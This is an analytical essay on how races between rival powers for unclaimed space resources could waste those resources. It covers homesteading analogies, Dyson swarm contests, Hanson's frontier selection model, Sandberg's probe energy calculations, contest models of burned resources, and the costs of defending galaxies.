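Finally, A will care mostly about the risk from its own system. Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, and the race would carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster if A won and a 25 per cent risk if B won, while a deal would remove all risk. The average risk from racing is 5.8 per cent, but racing is worth 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 of the prize to A, because B's system can cause a disaster only when A has already lost. If B believes its own system would also carry only a 1 per cent risk, it will want 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198. Together they demand 0.99 of the prize, which leaves only 0.01 for inspections and everything else a deal would need.

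## Why a race for unclaimed space could waste its resources

Nobody owns the asteroids, the stars or most of the Sun's light. If they go to whoever arrives first, a power can get a larger share by spending more to arrive sooner. Its rivals can do the same, and much of the extra spending then cancels out, as it does in an arms race. Hurrying creates no new resources, so the extra spending is mostly a deadweight loss. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought publication, lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the problems that AI could cause in quick succession.

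### Free land on the American frontier

Such races have happened on Earth. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, American settlers could claim up to 160 acres of federal land by living on it and farming it for five years. Whitney writes in *Economics 357*, a set of university course notes, that settlers therefore farmed early and at a loss to claim future profits.

Suppose a plot will be worth $1,000 when a railway reaches it, and anyone who farms it before then loses $100 a year. If the government sells the plot, the buyer pays up to $1,000 and waits for the railway. The payment goes to the government, so nothing is wasted. If the government instead gives the plot to the first settler, someone will arrive a year early and lose $100 to get it. Someone else will then arrive two years early, and this continues until a settler arrives ten years early and loses $1,000 by farming, which is the plot's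 full value.

The whole value disappears only if the settlers are equally good at surviving on the frontier. If one of them would lose only $60 a year, that settler could arrive slightly more than ten years early, beat everyone else and still keep almost $400. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* notes that early economic models of unowned resources predicted a total loss because they assumed identical users. It adds that later theory and observation found that some of the value survives.

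Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, gave the standard account of the homesteading rush. More recent work has looked for lasting damage. Allen and Leonard (2021) combined land records with satellite data and found that homesteaded land is put to worse use today than land the government sold for cash in the same period. Differences in land quality, legal title or the settlers themselves could not explain this. Allen and Leonard suggest that the early farms hindered later development. *There's No Such Thing As Free Land* finds lower incomes and property values today in areas more exposed to homesteading. These results concern the land's later use, so they don't show how much the settlers lost by coming too soon.

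Wei Dai asked the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) describes a similar race to settle the stars, whether economists agree that homesteading was wasteful. Hanson replied that economists agree the race brings settlers too early, but also that early settlers build things that make life easier for those who follow. In real cases it can be hard to tell which effect is larger. Hanson thought the answer was clearer for the stars, because his model has little innovation or shared infrastructure, so the race does make settlement too fast.

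### Collecting the Sun's light

The first such race in space would probably be within our own solar system. Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, expects it to be over a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Even a swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would receive about 2 million times as much as the Earth does. Its builders could mine asteroids for material, turn the material into collectors and use the power to mine more.

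Growth of this kind is slow at first and very fast at the end. In a 2013 plan by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, which Stone used as a starting point, mining lasts 31 years but 99 per cent of the material comes out in the last four. Stone calculates that a builder's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years of feedback. If the first builder had started with $500 million, a rival who noticed only after those four years would need $40 billion to catch up. Stone thinks a builder might pass off the early stages as ordinary asteroid mining, but gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working.

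The value of a lead depends on how fast the machines can copy themselves. Suppose A and B each double their collectors every year until they have used up all the sunlight, and neither can take what the other has. If they start together, each gets half. If A starts a year earlier, A gets two-thirds. A would give up to a sixth of all the sunlight for that lead, and B would give up as much to prevent it. If the collectors doubled every month, a one-month lead would give A two-thirds, and a one-year lead more than 99.9 per cent.

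Almost none of A's gain comes from using sunlight that would otherwise be wasted. The Sun should shine for roughly another 5 billion years, so for a power with linear values, an extra year of collection adds about one part in 5 billion to the total.

Stone describes another form of waste. One builder can shade another's collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun. The other can then move its collectors closer still, and so on until the collectors melt or cooling them is no longer worthwhile. A swarm of collectors in a tight orbit catches no more light in total than one farther out, so the contest only changes who gets the light.

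Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, doubts that any power would get such a lead. He argues that machines that could build a swarm could also build factories on Earth, so everyone who had them would already be growing as fast as possible. He compares letting a rival get a year ahead to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. He thinks rivals would see that a one-year gap was decisive and would not allow it.

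If Kokotajlo is right, a quiet takeover of the solar system is less likely, but a race that consumes many resources is more likely. In the homesteading example, settlers waste the most when they are evenly matched, and powers that all know how much a year's delay matters would all spend resources to avoid it.

Estimates of how long the race would last vary widely. Stone suggests between 20 and 60 years, but calls this a subjective opinion. Kokotajlo calculates that a billion-kilogram colony would have to grow about a hundred-trillion-fold to match the mass of Mercury, which takes some 47 doublings. At one doubling a month, this would take about four years if overheating didn't slow the machines down. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, the researcher Damon Binder estimates that a self-replicating economy would double roughly once a year, and at that rate the same growth would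 take about 47 years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that people rarely work out how hard a Dyson sphere would be to build.

The contest might also end before it reached space. One commenter told Stone that the economy could grow enough on Earth to give somebody a decisive advantage first. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* finds that a country with less than half of world output could not outgrow everyone else if the others traded with one another. Stone replies that a weaker power could still overtake a stronger one by moving into space early.

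Stone thinks whoever dominated the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving for the stars, and so gives the interstellar race little weight. Hanson's model describes what could happen if nobody had that control.

### Seeds and oases

In Hanson's model, space is a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A colony starts when a seed lands at an oasis. The seed might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. It carries what is needed to turn raw material into industry. The colony grows for a time and then launches its own seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it.

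Many seeds fail on the way, for instance by hitting dust. Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* the number that must set out for one, on average, to survive the trip. Each colony then founds *N*/*A* new ones. If it waits *s* years before launching and its seeds fly a distance *x* at speed *v*, its descendants advance at an average speed of

*x*/(*s* + *x*/*v*).

The colonies at the front are those that maximize this speed while keeping *N*/*A* at 1 or more. If they averaged more than one successor each, they could launch a little sooner, with fewer seeds, and move ahead without dying out. At the leading edge, *N* therefore equals *A*, and deaths in flight cancel all the growth at the oases.

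As an invented example, suppose a colony can launch 10 seeds after 20 years, 100 after 40 and 1,000 after 60. The next oasis is 100 light years away, the seeds travel at half the speed of light, and one in a hundred survives.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Average successors | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 45% |
| 40 | 100 | 1 | 42% |
| 60 | 1,000 | 10 | 38% |

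Colonies that launch after 20 years are the fastest, but their line soon dies out. Those that wait 60 years multiply quickly but fall behind those that wait 40. After 24,000 years, the 40-year line is 10,000 light years out, and the 60-year line is about 770 light years behind it.

Hanson's colonists also choose how far and how fast to fly, and how tough to make their seeds. If a trillion seeds would normally have to set out for one to arrive, a tougher design that halves the failure rate per light year cuts that number to a million. A colony at the front would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into each tougher seed. It would devote nothing to comfort, art or its own long-term future if it could use the same resources to expand faster.

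The waste comes from colonists using up one oasis after another to reach the next. Unlike homesteaders, who arrived before their farms could pay, colonists need not leave too early. Hanson finds, in the cases he could solve, that they should not launch seeds until growth at home has begun to slow, and he suggests that our descendants might likewise stay in the solar system until then.

### Why the fastest settlers would end up in front

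Hanson doesn't assume that people want to live like this. His argument is that the race would select for those who do, in the way that natural selection favours plants that spread their seeds well. It needs several premises:

1. Settlers differ in their aims and methods, or their descendants come to differ.
2. Colonies pass their aims and methods on to the colonies they found.
3. Nobody can control the frontier, because orders and punishments can't travel faster than light and would arrive too late.
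4. An empty oasis belongs to whoever lands first, and later arrivals have to make do with what is left.
5. Technology has stopped improving and everyone has it, so those behind can't catch up by inventing better ships.
6. The race lasts for enough generations that small differences in speed add up.

If all of these conditions hold, the frontier eventually contains only settlers who do whatever keeps them at the front, because those who stop to enjoy an oasis fall behind, whatever their reasons.

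In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this "Malthusian space colonization" and compares it to the spread of farming. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and farming spread even though almost nobody would have chosen the result.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter about life a million years from now, Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5 per cent chance his assumptions will apply well to at least a twentieth of our descendants.

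The model also predicts that the race would leave a great deal unused. Settlers in a hurry would take only resources that support rapid growth. Capturing most of a star's light or extracting much of its mass might take too long to be worthwhile. Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks largely untouched. He wanted to explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight if aliens have already spread through space, so he needed a model in which settlers leave some resources behind. He doesn't estimate what share of resources the race would consume.

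The 1998 paper allows for slower waves of settlers who use the resources the first wave ignored. A wave moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume. The 2008 chapter adds that a few colonists might stay where they had settled after the seeds had been sent onward. A family that diverted a tiny fraction of its resources to this would lose very little speed, and the colonists who stayed could eventually fill the whole region with life. Hanson thinks such cases are likely. The lasting damage would then depend on how much of the value was in the resources the first wave used up.

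### Can patient settlers keep up?

In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that a civilisation with good values need not lose this race. He imagined two civilisations that start spreading at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives. The Locusts care only about spreading as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' methods until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start building the world they want.

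This plan would barely slow the Eudaimonians. A probe that can build an industry at a distant star already has to carry a huge amount of information. Instructions to create good lives later might add a billionth to that, and Shulman guesses they would slow the journey by perhaps a trillionth. When the Locusts had gone 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Ordinary bad luck, such as hitting a meteorite, would matter far more.

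Even an advantage of a trillionth would decide the race if space offered new resources for ever. But the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go, and so how long selection has to work. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light years apart. To make up that distance within the 16.5 billion light years that Ord gives as the limit, the Locusts would need an advantage of about 6 parts in 10 billion. Shulman's guess of a trillionth is about 600 times smaller.

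Shulman also challenges the assumption that settlers' aims would drift. Living things mutate whenever they reproduce, but computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the errors. Assadi agrees that AI systems might preserve complex values indefinitely in this way, and adds that people could reset a system whose goals had changed. Error correction would stop patient settlers from gradually turning into Locusts, but it would not help if the settlers had different aims from the start.

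In a comment, Hanson accepted much of Shulman's argument. He agreed that a group which controlled a large part of the early frontier could end up with a large part of whatever resources the race didn't use up. But the group would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for its own purposes only once that oasis had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone pointed out in reply that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. But somebody would still have to want patient probes and build them before the race began.

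Shulman's argument is more convincing about who would win than about how much would be left. He accepts that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed at first, because arriving sooner would leave them with more in the end. They would stop earlier than the Locusts, since they would have no reason to burn the last resources once there was nowhere left to go. But they could not refuse to take part, because if burning a galaxy made the next journey 1 per cent faster, settlers who refused would lose a 10-light-year head start within about 1,000 light years.

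How many resources the patient settlers would have to burn depends on whom they are racing. In his 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Joe Carlsmith says that if both sides want to use the galaxies for something, even if one only wants paperclips, they both lose by burning them and would gain from an agreement to slow down. If the rivals are instead "locusts", who like burning resources, they would refuse the agreement. Carlsmith leaves open how much speed burning resources could add, which depends on the physics of space travel.

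A and B are more likely to be in the first case, at least at first, because governments, companies and most imaginable AI systems want resources for some further purpose. But A and B would have to agree early. Hanson argues in the 2008 chapter that while the economy around the Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped ships to overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Once that growth slows and enough varied settlers have left, no threat or reward from home can reach the frontier in time.

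Making settled oases easy to defend would not solve this problem. Assadi lists a strong defensive advantage, a world government and close cooperation between states as ways for communities to ignore competitive pressure. Defence can protect a community that already has its land, but it also makes reaching an empty oasis first more valuable, because whoever lands there can keep it. An agreement between A and B would therefore have to settle who gets the empty oases before either side launched. The error correction that could keep a probe patient might also keep it complying with the treaty, if each side could inspect the other's probes before they left.

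## Calculating how much a space race would burn

A treaty over the empty stars would save A and B very little if a race for them burned only a tiny fraction of what the winners ended up with. How much a race would burn depends partly on physics, which determines how much matter settlers must use up to reach a given speed. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculates this for civilisations with every technology that the laws of physics allow, including the ability to turn matter entirely into energy.

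### What speed costs

Suppose settlers have a stock of matter with mass *R*. They make a fraction *f* of it into probes and turn the rest into energy to launch them. Matter of mass *m* contains energy *mc*², where *c* is the speed of light, so the fuel supplies (1 − *f*)*Rc*². A moving probe has kinetic energy (*γ* − 1)*mc*². The factor *γ* is 1 at rest and 2 at 87 per cent of light speed, and it grows without limit as the probe gets closer to light speed. All the probes together need (*γ* − 1)*fRc*². Setting the two amounts equal gives *γ* = 1/*f*, and a top speed of

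*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²).

If half the stock becomes probes, they can fly at 0.87*c*. The table applies the formula to a journey of a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of space.

| Speed | Share of the stock that becomes probes | Kinetic energy per kilogram, in units of *c*² | Journey time, millions of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 87% | 0.15 | 2,000 |
| 0.8*c* | 60% | 0.67 | 1,250 |
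| 0.98*c* | 20% | 4.03 | 1,020 |
| 0.99*c* | 14% | 6.09 | 1,010 |
| 0.999*c* | 4.5% | 21.4 | 1,001 |

Reaching 0.99*c* instead of 0.98*c* takes about 51 per cent more energy and saves about 10 million years. Reaching 0.999*c* takes three and a half times as much energy as reaching 0.99*c* and saves another 9 million years. After that, no amount of fuel could save more than about one million years.

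For settlers with no rival, this would be a poor use of fuel. Arriving 10 million years sooner gives them 10 million more years of starlight, a gain of 0.2 per cent if the stars are like the Sun and have about 5 billion years left. But if B is flying to the same galaxy at 0.98*c*, and whoever lands first keeps it, those 10 million years determine who gets the whole galaxy.

Extra speed decides the race only if the rivals set out at nearly the same time. If B left 11 million years before A, A could not overtake it by flying at 0.99*c*, but if they leave on the same day, almost any difference in speed is enough to win. At 0.99*c*, adding a billionth of light speed takes only about six parts in 100 million more energy and gets A there about a year earlier over a billion light years. Each side can therefore keep outpacing the other with very little extra energy until the probes reach some technical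 limit.

Sandberg concludes that if two groups start at the same time and know everything about each other, the one with more resources wins every target, because it can send the same probes to the same places with more energy. The weaker group could aim faster probes at a few good targets, but the stronger one could do the same if it found out, so the weaker group depends on secrecy or luck. This affects A's odds as well as how much the race wastes. With 55 per cent of the launch resources and good information about B, A might expect to take nearly everything.

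### Braking, dust and heat

A probe must carry the fuel it needs to stop at its destination, which adds to the mass that has to be launched. With a perfect rocket that turns matter into light and fires it forwards, a probe must set out with 3.7 times the mass of its payload at *γ* = 2 and 19.9 times at *γ* = 10. Combined, Sandberg's launching and braking formulas give a total of 1/(1 − *v*/*c*) kilograms of matter used for each kilogram delivered at speed *v*, or 50 kilograms at 0.98*c*, 100 at 0.99*c* and 1,000 at 0.999*c*. Going from 0.98*c* to 0.99*c* therefore doubles the total matter used once braking is included, although the launch energy for a given mass rises by only 51 per cent.

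Weaker engines make high speeds impractical. A fusion rocket that had to stop from half the speed of light would need about 100 kilograms at launch for each kilogram of payload. To stop from 87% of the speed of light, it would need about 64,000 kilograms. Probes might need less fuel if they braked against thin interstellar gas with a magnetic sail or, on very long trips, let the expansion of the universe slow them down.

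Dust also limits how fast a probe can fly. At these speeds a grain explodes on impact, and Sandberg assumes that a probe survives only if the explosion has less energy than the chemical bonds holding the probe together. A grain of 2.5 micrograms is much heavier than typical interstellar dust but might still be common enough to matter. It would destroy a one-kilogram probe as strong as diamond at speeds above about 0.63*c*, while a ten-kilogram one would survive up to about 0.97*c*. Heavier probes can therefore fly faster, but they take more energy to launch.

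Settlers could also send spare probes. If a probe can expect one fatal collision on the way, they must send about three for one to arrive. If it can expect ten, they must send about 22,000, and if it can expect fifty, about 5 billion trillion. Because the number rises so steeply, settlers will usually need either a handful of probes or an enormous number, each as small and cheap as they can build.

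The gas between the stars hits a fast probe like a beam of radiation. At 0.87*c* it delivers about 46 kilowatts to each square metre of the probe's front surface, over thirty times as much as sunlight at the Earth. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997*c*. A long, thin probe with a front of one square centimetre could reach about 0.99995*c* (a *γ* of 96).

### Why the fuel bill is small

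Even with these limits, settlers would use little matter compared with what they could reach. Sandberg counts roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe. Suppose settlers sent a 500-tonne payload, the heaviest he mentions, to each star at 0.99*c*, with enough fuel to stop. Each trip would take 50,000 tonnes of matter, and all the trips together would take about a quarter of the mass of the Sun. At 0.999*c*, the total would be two and a half Suns. If a thousand probes had to set out for each one that arrived, it would rise to 2,500 Suns, still a negligible fraction of the 10²² stars within reach.

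His own calculation spreads the energy more cleverly. Settlers who want to reach the most distant places as soon as possible should not waste speed on near ones, so they launch everything at once and time it all to arrive together. If the most distant probes travel at nearly light speed, about 27 per cent of the stock becomes probes and the rest becomes energy. One solar system's worth of matter could then launch about 54,000 tonnes towards every star in the reachable universe. (The paper prints a tenth of this, apparently an arithmetical slip.)

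Settlers who need more speed can collect more fuel nearby first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light years away at 0.83*c* and arrives after 240 years. Its weaker rival can reach only 0.55*c*, so a direct flight would take it 361 years. If the rival first settles nearby systems and pools their resources for the long flight, it can arrive after 214 years.

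The plan works only if the weaker group spends at least 7 years gathering and no more than about 40. Earlier work by Sandberg and Armstrong estimated that putting new resources to use would take about 40 years, which would fill the whole window, though such a delay would hardly matter over millions of light years. The stronger group could also have gathered nearby resources first, so the plan depends on the stronger group making a mistake.

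Gathering fuel this way uses a small region. To reach a *γ* of 100 million, far higher than the dust would allow, settlers would have to harvest a region with a radius only 464 times as large as they need for *γ* = 2. One solar system can supply enough fuel for *γ* = 2, and a *γ* of 100 million would take at most 100 million solar systems, or 1 per cent of a galaxy with 10 billion stars.

Sandberg therefore rejects the view that settling space would waste a significant share of its resources, with two reservations. Rivals might use up resources long before they are most valuable. Once nobody can fly any faster, they might also send unlimited numbers of probes to improve their chances of winning.

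### Greenblatt, Ord and Dai on Hanson's race

In a 2026 online discussion, Wei Dai argued against the idea that a party with good aims can always match its rivals by copying their methods. That idea assumes that whatever one side loses, another gains, and Dai cited Hanson's race as a case where the competitors destroy part of the prize.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, doubted that the race would destroy much. As he understood it, settlers could launch a huge number of probes at close to maximum speed with a very small fraction of their resources, so burning more would not win them a larger share. He said he was not very confident and had not looked into it seriously.

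Dai replied with a language model's argument that each step towards light speed takes more resources than the last, so rivals would have to turn almost everything they had into propulsion. Another commenter objected that the argument had too few numbers, and that past a certain point another 9 after the decimal point in a ship's speed gives no meaningful advantage, while collecting the extra fuel takes time. The figures for a billion light years support the objection. A settler who spends more than about 10 million years gathering the fuel to exceed 0.99*c* would arrive later than one who left at once at 0.99*c*. Dai accepted that the argument was not conclusive.

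Toby Ord had spent some time on the problem the year before. He used to think Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlers would waste most of the galaxy's resources, but he had lowered the chance to about 30 per cent. One reason was that Hanson never estimates the fraction lost. His papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, since settlers might use up only the starlight emitted during the race.

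The loss could be small. If a race across a galaxy lasted 100,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, a star like the Sun would emit about one part in 50,000 of its remaining light in that time. That is less than one part in 100 million of all the energy in the star's matter.

Ord also doubted Hanson's argument that the race would select for ever more wasteful settlers. Settlers could probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, which leaves few generations for selection to act on. He thought this was less reassuring for journeys between galaxies.

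Dai had meanwhile shifted his argument from faster ships to more ships, including warships and escorts. Greenblatt's point about speed does not address this, because even if every ship flies at the same speed, the side that sends more may win more systems. Ord agreed that fleets might restore something like Hanson's conclusion, but he didn't know whether the argument worked. He thought people were still quite ignorant about the subject and had no strong argument either way.

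Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* also calls the size of the waste "pretty unclear" and says it depends on whether settlers could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to launch more probes or faster ones. In the worst case, the race could consume much of the possible value.

### A contest for a second galaxy

Dai illustrated his point with a small model. A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what it owns, and its share of the new galaxy equals its share of everything burned. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A finishes with

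0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

This is the contest model used for arms, with a prize of one galaxy, so each side burns a quarter of a galaxy, or half of what it owned. Each then wins half the new galaxy and finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the new galaxy, each would have finished with 1. Together they burn a quarter of the two galaxies combined.

The model applies most naturally to Sandberg's lottery tickets. If every ship travels at the limiting speed and chance delays decide which lands first, a side that sends two-thirds of the ships has about a two-thirds chance of landing first, so an extra ship always improves its odds. Burning one Sun could send about four 500-tonne payloads at 0.99*c* to every star in the reachable universe, so settlers who burned 10 billion Suns would send about 40 billion ships to each star.

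As in an arms race, the two sides burn less if one has a standing advantage. If A would win 80 per cent of the second galaxy when both burned the same amount, each burns 0.16 of a galaxy, and their combined loss falls from 25 to 16 per cent of the total. A finishes with 1.14 of the two galaxies, so it would accept any secure deal that gave it more than 57 per cent of them.

The result also depends on how large the prize is compared with what the rivals already have. If the prize is ten galaxies, A and B would each like to burn two and a half, but they have only half a galaxy each. They burn everything they start with, but that is only one galaxy out of eleven, or 9 per cent.

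| Galaxies to be won | Share of the starting stock burned | Share of everything burned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 100% | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% |

With two equal rivals, the loss peaks at a third of the total, counting both what they already have and the prize. This happens when the prize is just large enough to make them burn everything they have. A larger prize makes the loss a smaller share of the total, because the rivals cannot burn the prize before they win it. If A and B competed for the whole reachable universe in one launch from the solar system, they could burn at most one star's worth of matter out of 10²² stars' worth.

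### When each conquest pays for the next

The cap disappears if settlers can burn the resources they have just won to compete for those farther out. Dai suggested that direct flights may be infeasible or uncompetitive beyond some distance, perhaps ten times the average gap between galaxies. Ord counts 20 billion reachable galaxies, which makes the average gap about 10 million light years. With that limit, settlers would need well over a hundred hops to cross the reachable universe.

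Settlers on long flights have a reason to stop on the way, because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light could eventually get about 4 billion light years from home, but would get 86 per cent further if it stopped every billion years to speed up again. Stopping itself uses few resources, since only one probe has to refuel. The waste comes when rivals reach the same stop and burn what they find there to beat each other to the next one.

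A simple extension of Dai's contest shows how much the number of hops matters. It divides the reachable universe into a ball and the shells around it, all equally thick. Settlers fly from the solar system to the ball, then burn some or all of it to compete for the first shell, and so on outwards. They can't use leftovers from earlier shells, which have fallen too far behind. In the middle column, two equal rivals look only one hop ahead and play Dai's contest each time. In the last column, there are enough equal rivals to burn everything before each new hop.

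| Hops to the edge | Burned by two rivals | Burned by many rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| 2 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 46% | 51% |
| 10 | 49% | 73% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% |

Six equal rivals are enough for the share burned to reach 73 per cent in the ten-hop race, and about fifty are enough for it to reach 97 per cent in the longest one. Two rivals might also burn more than the middle column shows if they looked further ahead, since a lead at one hop brings more fuel for the next. The descendants of Hanson's settlers come to differ in their aims, which would tend to move the race towards the last column.

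*Relativistic Colonization*, an online essay, describes probes that refuel without stopping. They would gather matter and copy themselves in flight, sweeping through an entire galaxy at once, while a conventional probe would land and then spend tens of thousands of years spreading from star to star. Because the moving probes would win, the essay predicts that the race would burn a large share of the reachable resources, perhaps most of them, as rocket fuel.

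A probe travelling near the speed of light would have to burn most of the matter it collected along the way. Matter floating in space is almost at rest, and the probe has to bring it up to its own speed before using it. At 0.99*c*, even a perfect rocket would keep only about one kilogram out of every 14 it collected and burn the rest to accelerate that kilogram. At 0.999*c*, it would keep one in 45.

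A reader replied that collecting so much matter would slow the probe, and that detours to find it could cancel the benefit of going faster. Travelling at 0.999*c* instead of 0.99*c* cuts the journey time by less than 1 per cent, so a detour that lengthens the path by more than about 1 per cent wipes out the gain. The essay's author answered that probes could refuel rarely enough to keep an average speed above 0.9*c*. If so, they would leave most matter where it was, which weakens the prediction that they would burn most of everything.

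### How fast settlers could burn a star

All the large figures in the table assume that settlers have time to burn a galaxy before they must leave. If they cross the reachable universe in ten hops of 1.65 billion light years each, a rival that sets off at once at 0.98*c* finishes a hop only 34 million years after a beam of light would. Anyone who spends longer than that gathering fuel must lose to the rival, however fast their ships are.

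If starlight is the only fuel, settlers have time to burn very little of it. A star like the Sun emits about 0.7 per cent of its remaining light in 34 million years. With a hundred hops, each hop is shorter, so settlers can wait only 3.4 million years and would burn less than 0.1 per cent. On this assumption, more hops make the race less wasteful.

The result changes completely if settlers can turn the star itself into energy. Dai mentions one possible way, feeding matter into small black holes. Physicists expect black holes to radiate away their mass, and the smallest to do so fastest. Sandberg assumes that a mature civilisation can convert matter into energy freely. Neither calculates how long it would take to use up a star, let alone a galaxy. Thirty-four million years may well be enough, but a method that works in a laboratory might be far too slow to consume a star the size of the Sun.

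The share destroyed in an open race could therefore range from almost zero to about 0.97. It is near zero only if settlers reach nearly everything directly from home or depend on starlight, which keeps the loss below 0.01 even over ten hops. It reaches 0.97 only if many evenly matched rivals cross space in about a hundred short hops and turn entire galaxies into ships and fuel at each hop. With only two rivals and the same rapid conversion, the share is closer to 0.50.

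If "most" means more than half, Ord's 30 per cent chance of losing most of the resources implies an expected loss of roughly 0.15 or more, even if the race wastes nothing in every other case. With a loss of 0.15, a power with linear values and a 0.8 chance of winning would accept 0.68 of the prize. If it shared Greenblatt's view that settlers would burn only a small fraction, it would demand nearly 0.80.

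## Estimating the cost of defending, fighting over and using up settled space

After the race, A and B will each hold territory that the other might want. Their further losses depend mostly on whether capturing or defending a galaxy takes more resources.

Suppose each owns a galaxy. An all-out attack would give A a 0.8 chance of taking B's, and half of what it took would survive the fighting. Conquest is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of whatever B hasn't already spent on defence, and B is safe once an attack would cost A at least that much. If A must spend *r* units to overcome each unit of defence, B has to spend a share *x* of its galaxy, where *rx* = 0.4(1 − *x*), so

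*x* = 0.4/(*r* + 0.4).

| Cost to A of overcoming one unit of defence | Share of its galaxy that B must spend |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 80% |

If A needs the same protection against B, the right-hand column also shows the share of the whole prize that the two lose in an armed peace.

### War between galaxies

The AI researcher Beren Millidge analysed such a war in a 2025 essay, and Rob Wiblin presented the analysis in 2026 for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. In Millidge's scenario, two equally advanced civilisations live in neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, and each uses all the energy of its own galaxy. They are limited to known physics and have three kinds of weapon.

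Lasers give no warning, because nothing travels faster than their light. If a galaxy's lasers could together deliver 10³⁵ watts to one spot, they would break up a planet like the Earth in about a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, which doesn't follow from the figures given.)

Laser beams spread with distance, however. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), an online article, calculates that the beam from a laser one kilometre wide would be about 3 light years across when it reached the next galaxy. Even an array as wide as a planet would produce a beam about 3 million kilometres across. The article concludes that lasers are ineffective at this range. By the same formula, though, an array 2.3 million kilometres wide could focus its beam on a target the size of the Earth. An array of that size would be less than twice as wide as the Sun, so a swarm of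 collectors around a star could be wide enough, but all its lasers would have to fire in step.

Aiming is harder. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars move predictably over those 5 million years, but a habitat can change course. If it changed its speed by one metre per second, it could end up 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance from its expected position.

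A projectile can correct its aim as it approaches. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, each kilogram hits with the energy of about 28 megatons of TNT, but a defender who saw the launch would have some 280,000 years to prepare. Flying at 99 per cent of light speed would cut the warning to about 25,000 years but take nearly five times the energy. The defender could also use lasers to deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. A sideways push of one metre per second, given a light year out, makes it miss by about 35,000 kilometres. The projectile can steer back only while its fuel lasts, and the defender can keep pushing it with lasers powered by a star.

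An invasion fleet uses more matter per kilogram delivered than a projectile does, because it has to stop at its target. By Sandberg's formulas, sending a kilogram at 90 per cent of light speed uses up 10 kilograms of matter if it has to stop, compared with 2.3 if it crashes. The fleet's braking engines would be visible for thousands of years, and it would arrive with only what it had carried, to face the industry of an entire galaxy.

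According to Wiblin, Millidge concludes that conquering a prepared defender would use up more resources than it gained. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would end up with more of them by not attacking. Each galaxy would then stay with whoever reached it first, and few resources would be wasted after that.

Preparing for an attack takes resources, though. The defender has to draw the hydrogen out of its stars and spread it among billions of habitats on randomly shifting orbits. It also needs sensors far outside the galaxy, clouds of dust on the likely approaches and weapons hidden for a counter-attack. Wiblin accepts that this layout is somewhat less efficient than collectors around stars, but gives no figure. If it reduced what a galaxy could produce by a fifth, every owner who feared attack would lose that fifth even if nobody ever attacked.

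### When the defender might lose

Millidge's galaxies are evenly matched, but an attacker with a hundred times the defender's industry might send more projectiles than any defence could deflect. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) considers a small domain surrounded by a much larger civilisation. The call to attack spreads outwards at the speed of light, and the forces that can join in grow with the square of the time. In the paper's rough model, the resources needed to conquer the domain rise with the square of its radius, while its value rises with the cube. A domain twice as wide is therefore worth eight times as much but takes only four times the resources to conquer. An advantage in numbers matters less where two very large civilisations meet, because only forces within reach of the border can take part, and each side has about the same amount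 there.

Unknown physics could overturn the analysis. For example, if an attacker could bring one end of a wormhole to the target galaxy, an army could follow through it without crossing the space between, although the defender might move its own forces the same way.

Some attackers might not care whether conquest gains them resources. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a civilisation that wants above all to prevent suffering and meets another that plans to maintain a great deal of it. The first would gain by destroying the second's resources, even if it used up many of its own. Wiblin answers that an attacker with such a concrete aim could probably achieve it with fewer resources by negotiating, and that such a visible war might bring in others.

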